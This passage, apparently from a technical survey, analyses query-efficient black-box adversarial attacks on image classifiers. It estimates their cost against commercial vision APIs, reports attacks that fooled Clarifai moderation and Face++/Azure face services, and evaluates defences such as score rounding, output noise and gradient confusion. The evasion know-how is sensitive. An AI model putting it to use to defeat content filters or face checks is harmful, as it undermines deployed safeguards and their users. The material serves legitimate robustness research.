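The amount of data needed is probably best measured in images per class. Two thousand CIFAR-10 images provide 200 for each of the ten classes, and the 75,000 ImageNet images that Yan and colleagues used provide 75 for each of the 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues trained the same attack's reference models on 1,000 ImageNet images, or about one per class, which helps explain why those models hurt the attack more than they helped it.

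Adding training images helps more than adding reference models. With 2,000 training images, the attack needed a mean of 400 queries using VGG-19 as the only reference model and 392 using five models together. The failure rates were 0.6% and 0.3%, respectively. An attacker can therefore omit four of the five models with little loss in performance.

### When preparation pays for itself

Preparation is worthwhile if

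images attacked × queries saved per image × price per query > preparation cost

The spanning attack saved a mean of 260 queries per successful attack on the ResNet-50. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 per image for labelling the first million images a month, so 260 queries would cost $0.26. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $1.50 per 1,000 label detections, so the same queries would cost $0.39. These figures assume that the attack would save as many queries on a commercial service as on the ResNet-50, and that every query costs the same.

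The computation for a spanning attack costs less than a cent, so the main expense is the attacker's time. If collecting the photographs takes an hour that the attacker values at $50, the preparation pays for itself after 193 images at AWS's price and 129 at Google's. A very small attack may save no money, because Google does not charge for the first 1,000 detections each month and a typical full-space attack on one image needs only 590. With the span, the same allowance covers three images.

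But for an attacker who could use smooth patterns without any preparation, the relevant comparison is with those patterns rather than with full-space sampling. According to the rough comparison in the previous section, sampling from the span of photographs takes about 120 fewer queries per image than using tiles on a ResNet-50, but about 160 more on a VGG-16. On the VGG-16, the preparation would therefore not save queries, however many images were attacked.

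QEBA-I has the same problem. By interpolation between the reported success rates, it needed about 6,800 queries to bring half of the image pairs within an L2 distance of 12.3, while HopSkipJump needed 10,000. At the AWS price, this saves $3.20 per image, enough to recover even a $10 preparation cost after four images. But the bilinear version reached the same point after about 6,500 queries and had no preparation cost.

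The case for learned directions is stronger with the Subspace Attack, because Yan and colleagues compared it with an attack that already used tiles. On Inception-v3, it needed 425 fewer queries per image than that attack, saving $0.43. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, training the three reference models costs about $22, which the attacker recovers after about 50 images. Paying one cent for each of the 75,000 labels would add $750 and raise the break-even point to about 1,800 images. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids both costs.

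Reference models also have to run during the attack, which adds a cost for every image:

images attacked × (queries saved × price per query − running cost per image) > preparation cost

The Subspace Attack computes one reference gradient for every two queries, or an average of about 231 gradients per attack on Inception-v3. If each takes 10 milliseconds on the same GPU, they cost about a tenth of a cent in total, which hardly reduces a saving of $0.43.

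The computation spent on reference gradients matters much more to someone testing a model on their own hardware, where a query requires only computation. Computing a gradient takes about as much work as two queries to a model of the same size. With references as large as the target, the mean attack of 462 queries and 231 gradients would take as much work as 924 queries, more than the 887 that Bandits with tiles needs. Yan and colleagues kept the overhead low by choosing reference models that were smaller and older than most of their targets. P-RGF adds less overhead because it computes only one reference gradient for about every 50 queries.

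### When to prepare and when not to

Data-free sampling is almost always the better choice for attacking a few images. At the AWS price, a spanning attack on ten images saves $2.60 compared with sampling the full space, and tiles save a similar amount without requiring the attacker to collect photographs. Data-free sampling also suits inputs for which the attacker has neither examples nor a suitable model. If neighbouring values in those inputs are unrelated, the data-free option is to sample the full space.

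Learned directions make more sense for an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images or attack several classifiers. The subspace spanned by a set of photographs or gradient components does not depend on the target classifier, so the attacker can prepare it once and use it against every classifier that takes images of the same size. If a good reference model is already available, an attack such as P-RGF needs hardly any preparation, and the attacker can combine the model's gradient with tiles.

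Learning from unlabelled examples may also be the best option for inputs with many correlated values in no particular order. A gene activity profile, for instance, might contain 20,000 measurements, and a basis of 1,000 profiles would take up only 80 MB. None of the experiments on spanning attacks or gradient components covers such data, so the attacker would have to test the basis on the target. With score feedback, the attacker could use the slope comparison described earlier for smooth patterns, which would take 200 queries and cost $0.20 at the AWS price.

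## Do the savings hold on deployed and defended systems?

The price comparisons above assume that a commercial service answers queries the way a classifier on the attacker's own hardware would. Real services round the images they receive, may round or hide their scores, and can distort their answers on purpose. Each of these affects how much the attacker learns from a query.

### Tests on three commercial services

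In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model detected explicit images, the other moderated content more generally, and both returned confidence scores. The attack perturbed random groups of coordinates, presumably because PCA requires images representative of the training data, which the attackers knew nothing about.

The attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%) against the explicit-image model, using about 200 queries and one minute per image. In one example, the moderation model labelled a photograph of a drug and a syringe as "drug" with a confidence of 1.0, but labelled the altered version as "safe" with 0.67 confidence. No pixel value had changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

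If the 21 images were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 76% to nearly 100%. The test shows that a deployed classifier could be fooled with a few hundred queries, but not how many queries the grouping saved, because it didn't include an ungrouped attack for comparison.

In 2020, Li and colleagues compared QEBA and HopSkipJump on a face-comparison service from Face++ and a face-detection service from Microsoft Azure, using only the services' final decisions. They tested only one pair of images per service. On Face++, the goal was to produce a picture of a woman that the service would match to a particular man. On Azure, the attacks started from a photograph of a cat, and the goal was to produce a picture of the same woman in which the service would find no face.

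The comparison is of distortion, as is usual with decision feedback. After more than 6,000 queries on Face++, HopSkipJump's image still showed two pairs of eyes. On Azure, its image still showed the outline of the cat's ears. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother on both services. If HopSkipJump and the three versions of QEBA were equally good, HopSkipJump would come last on both services by chance one time in 16. The result agrees with the laboratory experiments, but two pairs of images are far too few to estimate the saving.

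Some newer attacks lack even this much evidence. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026) report experiments on models the researchers ran themselves.

### Rounded images and rounded scores

Laboratory attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but an uploaded image normally has 8 bits per colour channel, which allows only 256 values. In their offline experiments, Li and colleagues used probes whose L2 length was the current distance to the original image divided by the number of pixel values in the image. For a 224×224 image, which has 150,528 pixel values, that length is about 0.00008 at a distance of 12.3. After rounding, such a probe would typically change only about six of those values, so the attacker would be testing a very different direction from the one drawn.

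Li and colleagues corrected for this by rounding each image before sending it and using the rounded perturbation in the gradient estimate, so the estimate is based on directions that the service actually tested. However, the rounded perturbations no longer lie exactly in the chosen subspace. Rounding every value also introduces an error with an L2 length of about 0.44, so a probe must still be roughly that long before it dominates the error.

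Services can also round their scores. Suppose a small probe raises the probability of the true class from 0.996 to 0.998. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times, so the attacker measures a slope of zero. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities of undefended models to two decimals, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. Without rounding, the many-step versions had succeeded on nearly every image. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to rounding, so an attacker who expects it might exceed 28%. Rounding does not affect attacks that use only labels, and it gives legitimate users less precise scores.

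Whether an attacker sees scores may depend on how they access the system. Li and colleagues point out that Face++ gives scores to the developers who build on it, while someone logging in to a phone with their face learns only whether the check succeeded.

### When some answers cost more than others

A query to a filter for explicit images may cost the attacker much more if the filter flags it, because repeated violations can lead to a suspended account. Decision-based attacks probe around the boundary, so about half of their queries are flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* therefore replaces the number of queries with a total cost:

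total cost = c · (flagged queries) + (other queries)

Here c is the weight given to a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Ordinary attacks implicitly use c = 1. Earlier "stealthy" attacks counted only flagged queries, and made roughly a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones.

The framework changes both the search for the boundary and the gradient estimate. Binary search tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, but the new search tests a point closer to the cheap end, dividing the interval in the ratio 1:c. With c = 1,000, this made the search about 2.5 times cheaper. For the gradient estimate, the attacker moves the centre of the probes from the boundary into the region where answers are cheap. This makes expensive answers rarer and more informative, so each one receives more weight. If a share p of the answers is cheap, each cheap answer has weight 1 − p and each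 expensive answer has weight −p.

The accuracy of this estimate follows from the same reasoning as for HopSkipJump. Suppose the boundary is flat, and let s be the distance of the shifted centre from the boundary, divided by the typical distance that a probe moves towards or away from it. Then p is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and

cos(ĝ, g) ≈ φ(s) / √(p(1 − p)) · √(B/m)

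where φ is the standard normal density. At s = 0, half the answers are cheap and the factor in front of √(B/m) is the familiar 0.80. With c = 1,000, the best s is about 2.7, which makes 99.6% of the answers cheap. The factor then falls to 0.18, so an average query is much less informative, but the same budget pays for about 100 times as many queries. Overall, the shift has the same effect as multiplying the budget by 5.5. With c = 2, the gain is only 5%.

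The table gives the median L2 distortion on a vision transformer before and after the change. SurFree doesn't estimate a gradient, so only its search changed. GeoDA estimates the gradient and treats the boundary as flat, while CGBA combines gradient estimation with SurFree's circular search.

| Attack | c = 2, total cost 10,000 | c = 100, total cost 150,000 | c = 1,000, total cost 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
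| SurFree | 2.9 → 2.4 | 5.13 → 3.68 | 16.12 → 6.35 |
| GeoDA | 2.7 → 1.9 | 3.97 → 2.03 | 9.83 → 4.35 |
| CGBA | 1.6 → 1.5 | 2.13 → 1.42 | 9.67 → 5.61 |

CGBA gained almost nothing at c = 2 and a lot at c = 1,000, which fits the theory well. GeoDA gained more at c = 2 than unequal costs can explain, perhaps because *Rewriting the Budget* also modified the attack's search along the estimated gradient.

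The HopSkipJump results from the same experiments are harder to trust. The original attack ignores costs, so its distortion should depend only on the number of queries. Yet its reported distortion was 4.21 with the budget for c = 100, which allows about 3,000 queries, but 18.3 with the budget for c = 2, which allows about 6,700.

Shifting the probes can be combined with subspace sampling, and all three attacks in the table already used low-frequency cosines. Inside a subspace, the formula gains a factor of ρ and n replaces m, so the two savings multiply as long as the boundary is nearly flat.

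Services can also try to detect an attack from its queries, which are many slight variations on one image. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and looks for the patterns that attacks form, with a reported false-positive rate of 0.04%.

### Does a small subspace help when answers are noisy?

Rounding distorts the attacker's measurements as a side effect, but a service can also add noise deliberately. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds normally distributed noise to the returned probabilities. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes are a gap d apart, the chance that they swap places is Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (The paper divides by the variance where it should divide by the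 standard deviation.) With σ = 0.1, the chance is about 0.02% for a gap of 0.5 and 24% for a gap of 0.1, so legitimate users notice the noise mainly when the classifier is already uncertain.

The attacker is affected much more, because finite differences subtract two nearly equal scores. If a probe changes the score by 0.0001 and each answer contains noise of 0.01, the measured difference is almost entirely noise. Averaging k answers reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, so the attacker would need about 20,000 pairs of queries to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Attacks that use log probabilities also get a biased estimate, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Khan and colleagues gave the ZOO attack twice as many rounds and let it average over the noise, and the defence still reduced its success rate considerably.

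A well-chosen subspace should save even more queries under noise than without it. Let K = ρ²·m/n be the factor by which the subspace multiplies the value of an exact query. Suppose each measured slope contains noise whose variance is r times the average squared slope in the full space. Adding this noise to the earlier derivation gives

- full space: cos² ≈ (B/m) · 1/(1 + r)
- subspace: cos² ≈ (B/m) · K²/(K + r)

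The subspace therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of K²(1 + r)/(K + r). Without noise this is K, as before, but it approaches K² as the noise grows. For the subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions and ρ = 0.5, K is 4, and the factor is 4 with exact answers, 6.4 when the noise is as large as a typical slope, and nearly 16 when the noise dominates. The saving grows with the noise because the loss changes faster along the directions in a good subspace, so the same noise is smaller relative to the change.

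For the same reason, a badly chosen subspace raises the query count more when answers are noisy. If K is one half, the attacker needs twice as many queries with exact answers and up to four times as many with noisy ones. The cosine still cannot exceed ρ, although noise makes an attacker less likely to get close enough to that limit for it to matter.

The same argument applies to pixel rounding if the attacker does not correct for it, because the rounding error acts like noise in the measured slope. With K = 4, a probe half as long gives the same signal-to-noise ratio. The boundary's curvature also affects shorter probes less.

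### Answers that point the wrong way

An attacker can average out random noise, but not a consistent bias. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, build a defence on this idea. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters only the probabilities it returns. Let f be the true margin between the top two classes and f̃ the margin that the attacker sees. The defence looks for probabilities that

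minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

where ŷ contains the true probabilities and ỹ the returned ones. The more negative the dot product, the more the attacker's progress on the visible margin undoes progress on the real one. The defence cannot solve this problem exactly, so it uses the classifier's Jacobian to compute a misleading target direction and then adjusts the probabilities towards it. The predicted label always stays the same. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

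Javeri and colleagues tested four score-based attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack, the only one of the four not yet described, changes a small number of pixels by any amount. Random scaling is another defence, which multiplies the network's raw outputs by a random number before converting them to probabilities. The success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | Output noise | Random scaling | Gradient confusion |
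|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Bandits, L∞ | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 21.0% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion was the strongest defence in every row except Bandits under the L∞ limit. The successful L∞ Square Attacks against it averaged only 11 queries. Most succeeded on images where the initial stripes or the first few squares were enough to fool the model, which no defence can prevent without changing the predicted labels.

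The results were less clear on ImageNet with a vision transformer. Gradient confusion reduced the success rate of the L∞ Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence called AAA, which also distorts the scores, reduced it to 26.7%.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two versions of Square Attack adapted to defences, and report a worst case of 30.1% for gradient confusion. This is below the 33.8% for the ordinary attack, so the adaptations did not help. One of them averages ten outputs for the same query, which only wastes queries against a defence that always returns the same output. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an attack designed specifically for this defence. The defence should not affect attacks that use only labels, because it doesn't change the labels.

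Legitimate users keep the correct label but lose much of the information in the scores. On ImageNet, the L1 distance between true and returned probabilities averaged 0.58, above the nominal limit of 0.5. This means that about 29 percentage points of probability moved between classes on average. With output noise, the average distance was 0.26.

The misleading direction may not fully explain the defence's success. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the visible and true gradients were on average only 25° to 28° apart. An error of that size should make an attacker need about a quarter more queries, which hardly explains a fall from 87.8% to 4.2%. The scores may also jump between similar images, because the defence solves a new optimisation problem for every query. A good subspace would help an attacker deal with the noise from such jumps, but if the visible gradient is simply wrong, it would only help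 the attacker find the wrong direction sooner. Javeri and colleagues tested no attack with learned directions, so their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of its answers, by including adversarial examples in the training data. Bhagoji and colleagues compared three versions. The first used examples made in a single step, the second added single-step examples computed on other models, and the third used examples made in many steps. They attacked each model with full finite differences, which took about 62,000 queries per image, and with PCA and random groups of eight, which took about 8,000. These are the success rates for untargeted many-step attacks:

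| Dataset and training | Single coordinates | PCA | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-step | 76.5% | 50.7% | 27.5% |
| MNIST, single-step from several models | 96.4% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| MNIST, many-step | 11.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 100% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step from several models | 100% | 82.7% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, many-step | 54.6% | 51.3% | 42.4% |

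The attacks that used fewer queries still found most of the adversarial examples that full finite differences found on CIFAR-10, but they missed many on MNIST. Random groups had fooled an undefended MNIST network on 98.4% of images, almost as often as full finite differences, but against the model with single-step training they succeeded only about a third as often. Testing that model with random groups alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness. PCA did better than random groups on all three MNIST models, as it had in the targeted attacks on undefended models.

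The many-step training on CIFAR-10 also had mixed results. The model classified only 79.1% of unaltered test images correctly, and the attack success rates may include these ordinary mistakes.

Liu and colleagues tested their low-rank attack on four defended models and compared it with HopSkipJump. The largest gain was on a bird classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness. The median L2 distortion fell from 2.95 to 0.88, and the share of images successfully attacked within a distance of 2 rose from 26% to 76%. On a bird classifier protected by defensive distillation, the median fell from 2.65 to 1.16.

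The TRADES result is less impressive next to the undefended bird classifier, on which the same two attacks reached distortions of 2.64 and 0.82. The defence increased the necessary distortion by only about a tenth, although Liu and colleagues had trained the model with perturbations of up to 5. They trained it themselves because no trained model was available, and the training may not have worked well. The experiment shows that learned directions remain effective against a model trained this way, but this one was hardly more robust than an ordinary model.

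The other two models are a better test, because their developers trained them against L∞ perturbations before releasing them. Within an L∞ distance of 4/255, the low-rank attack raised the share of images fooled from 42% to 53% on one and from 24% to 41% on the other. Learned directions still helped, but much less than on the bird classifiers. These experiments also don't compare them with low-frequency patterns.
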